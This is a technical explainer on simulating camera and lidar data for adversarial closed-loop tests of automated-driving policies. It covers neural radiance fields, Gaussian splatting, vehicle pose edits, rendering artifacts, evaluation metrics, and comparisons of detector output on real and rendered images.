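# Rendering adversarial vehicle trajectories to test camera- and lidar-based driving policies

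## Why testing a camera or lidar policy requires simulated sensor data

A driving policy is the software that turns an automated vehicle's sensor data into a planned path or into steering and braking commands. The sensors are mostly cameras, often combined with lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to surrounding surfaces. Many systems use separate modules to detect other road users, predict where they will go and plan a path, while an end-to-end policy does all of this with one trained network. With either design, engineers want to know how the policy handles rare and dangerous events, such as an oncoming car drifting across the centre line. Too few of these events happen on public roads to draw statistical conclusions, and staging them among other people would be irresponsible.

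Engineers therefore test in simulation, often starting from a log, which is a recording of the sensor data and vehicle positions from a real drive. The policy drives the ego vehicle, and every other road user is called an actor. To turn an uneventful log into a hard test, engineers give an actor an adversarial trajectory, a path that a person scripts or a search algorithm finds to make the policy fail. For example, a car that passed harmlessly in the next lane might now be stopped in the ego vehicle's lane. The log has no camera images or lidar scans of the car there, so the test needs simulated ones.

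### Positions are easy to edit, images are not

Some planners take as input a map and a list of objects with positions, headings and speeds instead of sensor data, and leave perception to other software. A tester can alter a drive for such a planner by changing numbers in the list. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe each vehicle by its two coordinates, speed and heading, and search for dangerous trajectories without using images.

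An end-to-end policy takes camera images or lidar sweeps as input. As Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) point out in *NeuroNCAP*, simulators that track only objects cannot test such a policy in closed loop because they generate no sensor data. Replaying recorded images also works only briefly.

If the recorded car held a steady 15 m/s (54 km/h) and the policy under test brakes at a constant 4 m/s², the ego vehicle falls behind the recorded car by ½·4·*t*² metres. That is 0.5 m after half a second, 2 m after one second and 8 m after two, when the ego vehicle has slowed to 7 m/s. If the recorded camera was 12 m from a parked car at that moment, the ego vehicle is 20 m from it. An object's size in a camera image is inversely proportional to its distance, so the recorded image shows the parked car about 1.7 times too large. The parked car also grows from frame to frame as though the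 ego vehicle were still doing 15 m/s. A policy that receives these images responds to the recorded drive instead of its own. For a planner that works from an object list, correcting the distance takes one addition, 12 + 8 = 20 m.

Sensor re-simulation, the harder equivalent for images and lidar, computes the sensor data that the altered drive would have produced. Developers can model a whole town by hand in a game engine, as in the widely used simulator CARLA. This gives them full control of the traffic, but the streets look artificial. The alternative is to rebuild a recorded drive as a three-dimensional scene and render it from wherever the ego vehicle has gone. The two main techniques for this are neural radiance fields, which use a network to give the colour and density at each point, and Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as many coloured, semi-transparent blobs.

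### One round of the closed loop

In a closed-loop test the simulator carries out the policy's plan and produces the next sensor data from the resulting position. Ljungbergh and colleagues divide each round into four steps:

1. The renderer produces camera images for the ego vehicle's current position and heading, with every actor at its current place.
2. The policy takes these images, the ego vehicle's own state and a coarse command (left, right or straight), and outputs waypoints, the positions it plans to occupy over the next few seconds.
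3. A controller converts the waypoints into a steering angle and an acceleration.
4. A vehicle model applies these commands for one short time step and gives the new position, heading and speed.

The renderer then simulates the sensor data from the new position, and this repeats until the ego vehicle crashes or the scenario ends. The policy therefore replans many times in one test and does not finish most of its plans.

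For the third step, Ljungbergh and colleagues use a linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller that weighs the tracking error against the size of the commands. *Training end-to-end planners in sensor-level simulation* (Álvarez Guinarte, 2026) describes a simpler method, pure pursuit. The controller picks a point on the planned path at a distance *l* from the vehicle and steers along the circular arc that leads there. The arc's curvature is 2*y*/*l*², where *y* is the sideways component of that distance. For a point 10 m away and half a metre to the left, the curvature is 0.01 per metre, a gentle bend with a radius of 100 m. A separate controller handles the speed.

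The usual vehicle model is the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. Its state consists of the position (*x*, *y*), the heading *θ* and the speed *v*. With steering angle *δ*, acceleration *a* and wheelbase *L* (the distance between the axles), the state changes according to

d*x*/d*t* = *v* cos *θ*,  d*y*/d*t* = *v* sin *θ*,  d*θ*/d*t* = (*v*/*L*) tan *δ*,  d*v*/d*t* = *a*.

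The first two equations move the vehicle in the direction it points, and the third turns it along a circle of radius *L*/tan *δ*. The simulator multiplies each rate by the time step and adds the result to the old state.

The model assumes that the tyres never slip. Álvarez Guinarte considers this valid for the speeds and low accelerations of ordinary city driving, but an adversarial test aims to provoke high accelerations. At 15 m/s, with a wheelbase of 2.8 m and the front wheels turned by 10°, the model gives a turning radius of 16 m and a sideways acceleration of about 14 m/s². Ordinary tyres on a dry road can provide somewhat less than 10 m/s². Unless the simulator limits this acceleration separately, the ego vehicle can swerve around an obstacle that a real car would slide into.

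### Open-loop scores and what they predict

Simulating sensor data takes a lot of resources, and most researchers have long preferred open-loop tests, which take fewer. In an open-loop test, the policy receives recorded sensor data and outputs a plan, which is scored but never carried out, so the next input is again the recorded one. The traditional score is displacement error, the average distance in metres between the planned waypoints and the positions the human driver reached.

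Such a score can penalize a good plan, for example when a policy passes an obstacle on the left and the human driver passed it on the right. Small errors also cannot build up in open loop, so a plan slightly too far to one side receives only a small penalty. In closed loop, the vehicle follows that plan, the next image comes from a place where no human driver was, and the next plan is likely to be worse because the training data held few such images.

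Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for policies that had been tested both open-loop and closed-loop. The closed-loop tests used Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA with traffic that reacts to the ego vehicle. They compared the policies' rankings by displacement error and by driving score using Spearman's rank correlation *ρ*, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Since low error should go with good driving, a useful error measure would give a value near −1. They report −0.36 for seven policies, although the seven pairs of values they print give only about −0.14. Neither value is statistically significant. UniAD, an end-to-end planner, had the lowest error of the seven and the second-worst driving score. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a separate closed-loop benchmark,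 the planner VAD had the lowest displacement error, but UniAD drove best. The planner with the highest error also drove worst there, so the measure can catch very bad policies.

A better open-loop score exists. The benchmark NAVSIM takes a four-second plan made from one recorded frame, moves the ego vehicle along it on a map while the other vehicles repeat their recorded motion, and computes

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12.

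NC measures whether the policy avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. A failure in either can bring the whole score to zero. TTC is the time margin before a possible collision, EP is progress along the route, and C is comfort. Across eight policies, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between this score and the closed-loop driving score. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83. The collision term alone had a correlation of only 0.45, partly because all eight policies scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it, a range too narrow to distinguish them well.

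A ranking of eight policies is weak evidence, because the same policy's score can vary by about five points between Bench2Drive runs, and the eight have different network designs and sensors. The closed-loop score also comes from a simulator. Bench2Drive penalises slow driving heavily, which partly explains why progress predicts its results so well. For adversarial tests, the low figure for collisions matters more than the high figure for the total. An open-loop score may help rank policies for everyday driving, but it gives little reason to expect a particular policy to avoid a particular crash.

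Even without an adversary, policies that plan well on NAVSIM can fail when they drive in closed-loop simulation. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tested four policies whose plans succeed on 86–95% of NAVSIM's turns by having them drive through turns in three simulators built from real logs. They passed between 9% and 68% of these turns, depending on the policy and the simulator, even though the closed-loop pass rule was more lenient. Replays of the recorded human drives passed 88–100%.

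Closed-loop scores can mislead too. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measures how long a vehicle stands still. Across eight models, the score's correlation with stationary time was 0.97, compared with 0.06 for a corrected version.

### Four causes of a simulated crash

A policy driving in closed loop through a reconstructed log may hit a car on an adversarial trajectory because it made a bad decision, because the renderer gave it a faulty image, or because no driver could have avoided the crash in that scenario. The simulated controller, vehicle dynamics or actors may also have behaved unrealistically. More than one of these causes can contribute to the same crash, but only the bad decision is a fault in the policy.

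To show that a policy's decision caused a failure, an experiment must change the decision and little else. Gao and colleagues did this for failed turns by rotating each plan by the difference between the car's heading and the human path, a few degrees at most, and passing the corrected plan to the controller. This rescued 7 of 10 failed turns for one policy, 9 of 19 for another and 20 of 42 for a group of three. Rotations of the same size in a random direction rescued 0, 2 and 1, respectively. In the rescued turns, a slightly better plan was therefore enough without any change to the renderer. The experiment shows that the plans were at fault but not why the policies produced them, and the correction relied on the recorded human path, which no policy has.

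A rendering artifact is an error in the simulated sensor data that the real sensor would not have produced. Rebuilt scenes are most reliable near the recorded camera positions. Álvarez Guinarte lists holes, floating specks and wrong textures among the errors that appear further away. Moving vehicles are especially prone to artifacts because the log often shows them briefly and from few angles, and an adversarial trajectory may well expose a side of the vehicle that was never recorded. The policy may then fail to detect the vehicle, or brake for a smear that a real sensor would not have recorded, so an artifact can cause a false pass as easily as a false crash.

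*Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports preliminary experiments with a Gaussian-splatting simulator in which the change in images had only a minor effect, though the experiments were open-loop. Gao and colleagues report that artifacts do not account for the failed turns they studied. But in nine of ten of those failures the ego vehicle hit no other vehicle, so artifacts could still matter when the images show a car on a collision course.

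Xiao and colleagues test whether a collision was avoidable by keeping the actor's trajectory fixed and replacing the policy with a model of a careful and competent driver, a standard from UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping. A collision counts against the policy only if this reference driver avoids it. Of the crashes produced by three earlier kinds of scenario generator, 7%, 21% and 45% passed this test, compared with 88.7% for their own generator. An engineer would thus have learned little about the policy from most of the earlier methods' collisions. The results depend on the choice of reference driver. The 88.7% falls to 79.7% with a Japanese driver model and rises to 97.1% with a model based on formal safe distances. The main reference driver can also only brake along the original path, so the test may exclude crashes that a swerve would have prevented.

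Errors in the rest of the simulation are easy to overlook because they don't show in the images. When Gao and colleagues replaced the controller in one simulator with the kind used in another, the number of turns their own policy passed fell by half. They tested this with only one policy and one training run, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown. Errors in vehicle dynamics can also make a policy look better than it is, as with the impossible swerve at 15 m/s.

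Actors that only replay the log can hit the ego vehicle because they don't react to it. In the braking example, if a second car follows 6 m behind the recorded one, it hits the ego vehicle from behind after about 1.7 seconds, when the ego vehicle has fallen 6 m behind its recorded position. Many benchmarks use rules about fault to filter out such collisions. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses rules that follow those of the planning benchmark nuPlan. A collision is the policy's fault if the ego vehicle runs into something ahead of it, but not if the ego vehicle was standing still or another vehicle struck it from behind.

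Fault rules of this kind don't check whether the other car could have moved as it did. Xiao and colleagues counted the time steps at which the attacking vehicle exceeded 7 m/s² of acceleration or braking, 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration, or a limit on how abruptly acceleration may change. The three earlier methods broke at least one limit in 13%, 36% and 73% of the steps, and Xiao and colleagues' own method did so in 0.04%. A real driver can exceed 3 m/s² sideways in an emergency, so some of these steps are violent but physically possible.

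## How recorded drives are rebuilt so that vehicles can be moved in camera images

Conventional computer graphics can render a real street from any position, but it needs the shape and material of every surface and the light falling on it, which are still very hard to estimate from photographs. Neural rendering instead fits a scene model directly to the recorded images. The program renders the model from a recorded camera position, compares the result with the real image, adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the difference, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. The fitted model can also render views from places where no camera stood.

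### Adding up colour along a ray

The network in a neural radiance field (NeRF) takes a point in space and a viewing direction and outputs a density *σ* and a colour *c*. The density depends only on the point. The colour also depends on the direction, which allows for highlights that shift as the viewer moves. Lindström (2026), in *Neural Rendering for Autonomous Driving*, sets out the calculation for one pixel. The renderer follows the ray from the camera through the pixel and queries the network at a series of points along it. If neighbouring points are a distance *δ* apart, the stretch of ray at point *i* blocks a fraction *α*ᵢ = 1 − exp(−*σ*ᵢ*δ*ᵢ) of the light. The pixel's colour is then

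*C* = Σᵢ *T*ᵢ *α*ᵢ *c*ᵢ,  with *T*ᵢ = (1 − *α*₁)(1 − *α*₂)…(1 − *α*ᵢ₋₁).

*T*ᵢ is the fraction of light that gets past everything in front of point *i*, so near surfaces hide far ones. Suppose a ray meets a stray speck with *α* = 0.3, then a car door with *α* = 0.9, then a solid wall. The speck contributes 0.3 of the pixel's colour, the door 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and the wall the remaining 0.07. A mostly transparent error close to the camera can therefore discolour everything behind it.

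This calculation is slow because a full-HD image has about two million pixels and each one needs many network queries. Gaussian splatting (3DGS) keeps the sum but replaces the network with a long list of three-dimensional Gaussians. Each Gaussian has a centre *μ*, an opacity *o*, colour coefficients and a covariance matrix *Σ* that describes its size and orientation. The covariance is *Σ* = *RSS*ᵀ*R*ᵀ, where *S* contains the lengths of the Gaussian's three axes and *R* is a rotation.

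Instead of searching along each ray, the renderer projects every blob onto the image, where it becomes an ellipse with centre *μ*ᴵ and covariance *Σ*ᴵ = *JΣJ*ᵀ. Here *Σ* is in camera coordinates, and *J* is a linear approximation of the camera's projection around the blob's centre. At pixel *p* the blob has

*α* = *o* · exp(−½ (*p* − *μ*ᴵ)ᵀ (*Σ*ᴵ)⁻¹ (*p* − *μ*ᴵ)),

which equals *o* at the centre of the ellipse and fades outwards. The renderer sorts the blobs by depth and adds up their colours from front to back with the same formula as before. Training starts from a cloud of points, usually from lidar or from matching features between photographs. As it proceeds, the program copies or splits blobs where the image lacks detail and deletes those that have become transparent.

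Rendering speed matters for closed-loop tests. A 20-second test with six cameras, each producing two images per second, needs 240 images. UniSim, a NeRF-type simulator, renders 1.25 full-HD images per second on one graphics card, so it would need over three minutes. Huang, Azfar and colleagues (2026), in *Real2Sim*, report about 28 images per second with Gaussian splatting, which would reduce the time to less than nine seconds. The comparison is rough because they used a faster card and a different image size. However, Lindström also reports a roughly tenfold gain between two simulators from his own group.

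### One model for the street and one for each vehicle

Both methods assume that nothing in the scene moves. When a car drives through the recording, no fixed set of blobs fits all the images, and the reconstruction contains a smear along the car's path. One solution is to let each blob's position, colour and opacity change over time. Lindström finds that such models reproduce the recorded views well but do not necessarily recover the true motion, because they can also match the images by fading blobs in and out. A tester also cannot move a van in such a model, because the model doesn't identify which blobs belong to the van.

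Simulators for testing therefore combine a static model of the street with a separate model of each vehicle. *UniSim* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) builds both from a single recorded drive. It uses the lidar points to find the surfaces of the street and stores detail only near them. The modelled volume extends from 80 m behind the ego vehicle's first position to 80 m beyond its last, and is 120 m wide and 40 m high. A separate model covers the sky and anything further away. Each vehicle is modelled in its own coordinate system, centred on its bounding box, and its motion is stored separately as a list of positions and headings.

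UniSim stores each vehicle as a short code, and one network shared by all vehicles expands the code into a full 3D model. The network encodes what vehicles have in common, so it can estimate a car's hidden parts from its visible parts and from other cars. To put a vehicle into the street, the simulator replaces the empty space at that position with the vehicle's model. The renderer adds up abstract features instead of colours along each ray, and an image network turns them into the final picture. This produces cleaner images, but some of what the policy receives comes from the image network instead of the 3D model.

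NeuRAD (2024), which Lindström developed with Adam Tonderski, Georg Hess and others, is the renderer in Ljungbergh and colleagues' closed-loop tests. It also separates the street from the vehicles, and it models how real sensors distort a scene. Most car cameras read an image row by row, which is known as rolling shutter. At 15 m/s, a camera that takes 30 milliseconds to read an image moves 45 cm between the first row and the last. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a side-facing camera would show a vertical pole 5 m away leaning by 90 pixels. A model that assigns the whole image to one camera position can't represent this lean correctly, so it blurs the pole. NeuRAD instead gives each ray its own starting point. It also learns a colour correction for each camera, because the cameras on one car differ in exposure and white balance.

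Later simulators use the same design with blobs. In Street Gaussians, the method that Huang and colleagues build on, each vehicle is a cluster of blobs whose colour coefficients vary smoothly over time, because a car looks different as it moves from sun to shade. These colours can be wrong after an edit. If a car drove under a bridge three seconds into the log, its model darkens at three seconds wherever the tester has put it, unless the tester also changes the colour.

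These methods need a bounding box for each vehicle in every frame, and errors in the boxes blur the vehicle. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a box misplaced by 10 cm shifts the texture of a car 10 m away by 10 pixels, and training averages the misaligned copies. Yang and colleagues therefore adjust the boxes during training, which visibly sharpens the vehicles. In *HUGSIM*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that adjusting the boxes freely gave poor results, so they required each vehicle to follow a simple motion model, in which it moves in the direction it points. IDSplat, a more recent method from Lindström's group, needs no human annotation. It finds vehicles with general-purpose image-recognition models and matches them from frame to frame.

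### The edit, step by step

Once the vehicles are separate, an adversarial trajectory changes only the list of positions and headings. Li, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *DecoupleGS*, give the calculation for Gaussian splatting. For each simulated moment, the program does the following:

1. It removes the vehicle from its recorded place by leaving out its blobs. The street behind it appears correctly if the cameras recorded that part at another time. If they never did, there is a hole or a guess. A parked car often belongs to the static street model, so the tester must first separate it with a bounding box before making it pull out.
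2. It takes the vehicle's new pose from the adversarial trajectory. The pose consists of a rotation *R* and a position *t*. A trajectory on a map gives only two coordinates and a heading, so the height and tilt must come from the reconstructed road.
3. It moves every blob of the vehicle by *μ*′ = *Rμ* + *t* and *Σ*′ = *RΣR*ᵀ. Take a blob on the left side of a car, 1 m ahead of the centre and 0.9 m to the left. If the car turns 15° to the left and its centre goes to a point 20 m ahead and 3 m to the left, the blob ends up 20.7 m ahead and 4.1 m to the left. The second formula turns the blob itself. Without it, the flat blobs that make up the door would keep their old direction and stand out like the slats of a blind.
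4. It rotates the view-dependent colour. The colour coefficients belong to a set of functions on the sphere called spherical harmonics, and a matrix calculated from *R* converts them to the new orientation. The blob then has the same colour as before when viewed from the same side of the car.
5. It merges the vehicle's blobs with those of the street, sorts them all by distance from the new camera position and adds up the colours. The order matters. In the earlier example with the speck, the door and the wall, sorting the door in front of the speck would reduce the speck's share from 30% to 3%.

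The fourth step rotates the coefficients with the car, which keeps the car's appearance self-consistent but can make its lighting wrong. A highlight on the bonnet depends on the sun's direction, which does not change when the car turns. The rotation turns the recorded highlight with the car, as if the sun had moved too. Li and colleagues treat the remaining lighting error as a separate problem.

Huang and colleagues show images of three such edits. They move a black car from the left lane to the centre lane, turn a white car 15° to the right, and place a copy of the white car two car lengths ahead. They also add a physics solver that treats each blob as a particle with mass, so that vehicles deform and bounce after an impact. The solver is useful for generating crash footage but matters little for a test that ends at the first contact.

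### Sides of the car that the log does not show

The quality of a vehicle model depends on the views used to build it. If the camera moves 2 m sideways relative to a car 10 m ahead, the viewing angle changes by about 11° (arctan(2/10)). At 40 m, the same shift changes it by about 3°. Turning the car is a much bigger problem, because a 30° turn changes the viewing angle by 30° at any distance.

Moving a recorded car can expose parts of it that the log never showed. For example, where traffic drives on the right, the camera views the front and left side of an oncoming car 10 m ahead and 3.5 m to the left, at 19° from head-on. If an adversarial trajectory makes the car veer across the centre line, turning it 30° towards the ego vehicle and putting it directly ahead, the camera views it at 30° from head-on on the other side. The car's right side, which is missing from the log, then fills part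 of the image.

Most vehicles are symmetrical, so Yang and colleagues use the recorded side to fill in the missing one. During training, the program randomly flips the left–right coordinate of the point it queries, along with the viewing direction, so images of one side also train the other. Their pictures show a clear improvement when the ego vehicle changes lane and the hidden side comes into view. But mirroring also copies lettering, dents and sunlight to a side where they do not belong. It also doubles errors in the vehicle's position, so if the bounding box is 10 cm off centre, the mirrored side is 20 cm from where it should be. Mirroring cannot supply a missing front or rear, so the front of a car recorded only from behind has to come from what the model learned about other vehicles.

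Another option is to replace the car. Zhou and colleagues insert more than 100 vehicles reconstructed from 3DRealCar, a collection of real cars photographed from all sides. From random viewing angles, these looked better than the vehicles rebuilt from the driving logs. However, the replacements keep the lighting of the place where they were photographed, which introduces a different artifact.

### Blur, light and contact with the road

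Even a side of a car that the camera recorded lacks detail when the car comes much closer than it was in the log. With the 1,000-pixel camera, one pixel covers 4 cm of a car 40 m away. If the camera never recorded the car from closer than that, and the adversarial trajectory brings it to 8 m, each recorded pixel has to cover 5 × 5 pixels of the new image. The car's outline may still be sharp because lidar helps to locate it, but number plates, lamps and door gaps become smeared. Turning the car can also stretch the recorded texture. The side of a 4.5 m long car appears about 1.5 m wide when seen at 19° from directly behind, and the same texture has to fill 2.5 m at 34°.

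Lindström describes filters that stop blobs from becoming finer than the detail in the recorded images. The filters prevent spikes and flicker when the camera moves closer, but they cannot recover detail missing from those images.

The reconstruction stores a surface's colour together with the light that fell on it, so a car recorded in the shade of a building stays dark when the tester moves it into the sun. To correct this, Li and colleagues average the colour coefficients of the street blobs around the car, giving more weight to those that are near and visible. They then adjust the car's colours with a linear formula fitted beforehand on example cars under many kinds of light. This takes little time because no network has to run for each frame. The average describes only general brightness and tint, so it is unlikely to reproduce a sharp reflection of a particular building in a car door.

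The reconstruction treats a vehicle's shadow as part of the road, so the shadow does not move with the vehicle. If a car was parked throughout the log, its old shadow can remain on the road as a dark patch, and the car has no shadow at its new position. Zhou and colleagues observe that inserted cars without shadows often seem to float. Under each car they place a flat layer of dark blobs, fading towards the edges, which is correct only if the sun is directly overhead. Li and colleagues darken the road under the car according to the strength of the light, so the shadow is fainter on a cloudy day. Neither method produces the long shadow that a car casts across the next lane in the evening.

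Inserted cars may also float above the road or sink into it. On a road with a 2% upward slope, the surface rises 60 cm over 30 m, so a car moved that far forward at its old height would be buried almost to the tops of its wheels. Smaller errors are harder to notice but can still matter. If the camera is 1.5 m above a flat road and the car hovers 20 cm above the surface, its tyres appear in the image where the tyres of a car about 15% further away would be. A policy that judges distance partly by where a car touches the road could overestimate the distance to a car 20 m away by about 3 m and brake late.

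To place the car at the right height, Li and colleagues find the street blobs above and below each bottom corner of its bounding box and average their heights, weighted by opacity. They then fit a plane through these averages, which also gives the car's tilt. This method requires the blobs to lie on the road surface, but away from the recorded path they often don't.

### The road away from the recorded path

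An adversarial trajectory often forces the ego vehicle to swerve, and the renderer must then show the street from positions the recording car never occupied. Zhou and colleagues found that lane markings in particular become distorted. The blobs that represent the road can match every recorded image and still be at the wrong height.

If training puts the blob for a lane marking 20 m ahead on the correct line of sight but 1 m too close, the blob sits 7.5 cm above the road. This doesn't change the image from the recorded position. If the camera moves 2 m sideways, however, the blob shifts 5 pixels too far, while a marking 15 cm wide covers only 7.5 pixels at that distance. Neighbouring blobs have different errors, so a straight line looks wavy or broken. This can change the path planned by a policy that uses these markings to keep to its lane.

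Adding depth measurements does not fully solve this. A renderer calculates a pixel's depth as an average over the blobs along the ray, so two half-transparent blobs at 18 m and 22 m can average to the correct 20 m. After the same sideways shift, the blobs separate by about 20 pixels and the marking appears twice. Zhou and colleagues instead constrain the shape of the ground. They use flat, horizontal blobs and penalize height differences within each short stretch of road, measuring height relative to the nearest camera position. This also works on hills because the recording car followed the slope. Kerbs and potholes within a stretch are likely to come out flatter than they are, since the penalty applies to real height differences as well as errors.

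There is no similar remedy for objects at the edge of the scene. A lane change can reveal a parked car or a side street that was hidden throughout the recorded drive. In one example from Yang and colleagues, their simulator has difficulty rendering an object that was completely out of view before the lane change.

### Pedestrians, glare and rain

Moving a rigid model works for cars and fairly well for cyclists. Pedestrians swing their arms and legs, so a rigid model averages their poses into a blur. OmniRe, a Gaussian method that Lindström discusses, fits a jointed model of the human body to each person in the log. It must first estimate the body's pose from the video, which is difficult when the person is partly hidden, and it handles only standard body shapes and ordinary ways of walking. This limits tests in which a pedestrian steps into the road. The tester can change the person's path,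 but someone who was strolling in the log will still swing their legs at a strolling pace when moved at running speed, unless the simulator animates the body separately.

Lens flare violates a more basic assumption, that everything in the image either has a fixed place in the world or belongs to a tracked vehicle. Flare moves with the camera, so training reproduces it by placing semi-transparent specks in the air. Lindström reports such specks from flare and strong glare, as well as thin objects that become see-through after long exposures at night. Raindrops on the lens and spray behind a lorry should cause similar errors, since they do not stay in place either. An edited trajectory can send the camera through one of these existing specks or move it to where a speck covers the attacking car.

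### Which errors arise in time to matter

An artifact can change the outcome of a test only while the policy can still avoid the crash, and how long the policy has depends on the type of attack.

An ego vehicle approaching a car stopped in its lane has to decide early whether to brake. At 15 m/s, braking at 7 m/s², it needs 16 m to stop, or about 24 m with a half-second reaction time. Moving the stopped car 2 m sideways at 24 m changes the viewing angle by only 5°, so the car is easy to render if the log showed it from behind at a similar distance. Blur at 8 m hardly matters because braking can no longer prevent the crash. Errors in height, shadow and lighting are more likely to cause a false result because they are present at every distance.

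An attacking car that cuts in travels in the same direction as the ego vehicle. If the attacker drives at 10 m/s and the ego vehicle at 15 m/s, the ego vehicle needs less than 2 m of extra gap to slow to the attacker's speed at the same braking rate, plus 2.5 m to react. The policy can therefore still prevent a crash when the attacker is 5–10 m away. At 5 m, a 2 m sideways shift changes the viewing angle by 22°, and the car is also turned and fills much of the image. Cut-ins therefore involve both close-range blur and unfamiliar viewing angles while the policy can still prevent the crash.

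An oncoming car that veers across the centre line reveals a side that was never recorded. Because the two vehicles approach each other at up to 30 m/s, the policy must react when the other car is 50 m or more away and only about 36 pixels wide. At that size, the car's apparent heading probably matters more than the quality of its paintwork, because a wrong or missing side could make the car appear to be still driving straight.

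Of the errors described here, adversarial trajectories most strongly cause errors on sides of the attacking car that the recording did not capture, and blur when that car is close. Next are errors in the car's lighting and contact with the road, followed by distorted lane markings, which mainly affect tests in which the ego vehicle swerves. These estimates are based only on geometry. They indicate when a rendered image is likely to be wrong, but a given policy may not be affected by some of the errors.

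### Repairing images and generating them

Diffusion models, the technique behind most image generators, can fill gaps that no reconstruction method can, because they have learned from large amounts of driving footage what the back of a van or a stretch of kerb usually looks like. Lindström distinguishes two ways of using them. A simulator can pass each rendered image through the diffusion model, which sharpens it and removes specks but leaves the 3D scene unchanged. Alternatively, developers can use the model to generate images from positions away from the recorded path and add these to the 3D scene's training data.

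With the first method, if the repair model treats each frame separately, a smear on the attacking car may become a tail lamp in one frame and a reflector in the next. The second method renders all later images from one 3D scene, so they agree with each other, although conflicts between the generated training images can still cause blur. Zhou and colleagues object that diffusion models make training slower and more complicated, and that the views they generate do not always agree. They prefer physical constraints, such as assuming that the road is flat. But these constraints only help where the shape is known in advance, and there is no similar rule for the unseen side of a lorry.

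Some developers skip reconstruction and use generators such as the GAIA series, Cosmos and the Waymo World Model. In these, a network trained on driving video produces new video from a description of the situation and the ego vehicle's actions, with no explicit 3D scene in between. Such a model can generate a snowstorm or a street that nobody recorded, and it isn't tied to a recorded path. According to Lindström, the main drawback is a lack of precise control. The tester can specify where a car should be, but the method doesn't guarantee that the car appears exactly there or keeps the same shape between frames and between neighbouring cameras.

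In a collision test, the simulator records a crash when the bounding boxes of the two vehicles overlap, but the policy never receives those boxes. In a reconstructed scene, one pose determines both a car's box and the position of its blobs, so the image and the crash check agree to within the accuracy of the reconstruction. With a generator, the car in the image may be half a metre to the left of its box. If the policy then passes the visible car with 30 cm to spare, the simulator can still record a crash.

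Where information is missing, reconstruction often leaves a blur or a hole that a person checking the images can find, while a generator fills the gap with something plausible, so a false detail may go unnoticed. Researchers increasingly combine the two methods by giving a generator the reconstructed scene as a guide. Saving the reconstructed image alongside the generator's repaired version would let a tester check later which parts of the attacking car came from the recorded drive.

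## Paired tests: the same view in real and rendered images

Geometry can suggest where a rendered image is likely to be wrong, but it takes an experiment to show whether the error changes a model's output. The simplest experiment runs the model on a recorded camera image and on the simulator's rendering of the same moment, from the same position and with every actor in its recorded place. The scene and the model's weights are the same in both runs, so any difference in the output comes from the rendering.

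Researchers call this difference the real-to-sim gap. Lindström distinguishes it from the better-known sim-to-real gap, which appears when developers train a model in simulation and then use it on real sensor data. Here the model is trained only on real images and tested on rendered ones. A rendering artifact may also make a car easier to detect than it would be on the road, so the gap does not always worsen the model's performance.

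A fair comparison of real and rendered images needs real images that the reconstruction was not fitted to. Engineers hold back some frames of the log, reconstruct the scene from the rest and render the missing frames. Researchers call these interpolated views because each lies between camera positions used in the reconstruction.

The gap can be measured by performance drop or by detection agreement. Performance drop is how much the model's score against human labels falls from the real images to the rendered ones. Detection agreement is how closely the model's outputs on the two versions match, without using the labels. Suppose ten cars surround the ego vehicle, and a detector finds eight in the real images and eight in the rendered ones, but only six cars are on both lists. The score is the same, but the detector misses two cars in the rendered images that it found in the real ones. If one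 of them is the attacking car, the policy may crash in simulation where it would have braked on the road.

### Three detectors and a mapping model

The NeuRAD and UniSim papers checked the gap between real and rendered images on small sets of images, as a side experiment. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (Lindström, Hess and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of it. The study used NeuRAD to render images from nuScenes, a public collection of 20-second drives in Boston and Singapore. It included only the 111 of 150 validation scenes recorded in daylight without heavy rain, because no renderer for driving scenes could handle lens flare and water spray. The results therefore describe the conditions in which rendering works best.

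The camera positions were also easy to render from. The cameras in nuScenes take 12 images per second, and the researchers held back only the frames with human labels, about one in six. For a car moving at 10 m/s, NeuRAD had therefore trained on images taken less than a metre before and after each one it had to render.

The tests used three camera-based detectors. FCOS3D works on one image at a time, while PETR and BEVFormer combine all six cameras. The main score was mean average precision (mAP). For each object type, the scoring program ranks the detections by confidence. As it accepts more of them, it computes the fraction that are correct (precision) and the fraction of real objects found (recall). The area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over object types, gives a score from 0 to 100.

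The mAP of FCOS3D fell from 32.2 on real images to 13.5 on rendered ones, that of PETR from 38.6 to 20.2 and that of BEVFormer from 38.4 to 29.1. PETR and BEVFormer perform almost equally on real images, but BEVFormer leads by about nine points on rendered ones. An engineer who compared the two in this simulator would prefer BEVFormer because it tolerates NeuRAD's images better, which does not help on the road. The gap between real and rendered performance depends on both the renderer and the model, so a small gap for one policy is not evidence that another policy's gap will be small.

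Most of the loss came from objects that the detectors missed or falsely detected. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) is half mAP and half a measure of how accurately the detector places, sizes and orients the objects it finds. FCOS3D's NDS fell from 39.8 to 28.8, but with the mAP half removed, the remaining accuracy score fell only from about 47 to 44.

To compute detection agreement, Lindström and colleagues calculated the NDS twice, once treating the real-image detections as correct and once treating the rendered-image detections as correct, and averaged the two. Detections match if their centres are within 2 m of each other, and identical outputs score 100. FCOS3D reached 46.3, PETR 55.4 and BEVFormer 76.6. Even BEVFormer's score could hide differences that matter for driving, because matched detections can be up to 2 m apart and a traffic lane is only about 3.5 m wide.

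Agreement also declined with distance. The nuScenes protocol counts objects only up to 30–50 m away, depending on type, so the study has no measurements beyond that range. A policy has to detect an oncoming attacker from farther away, where the trend suggests agreement would be lower.

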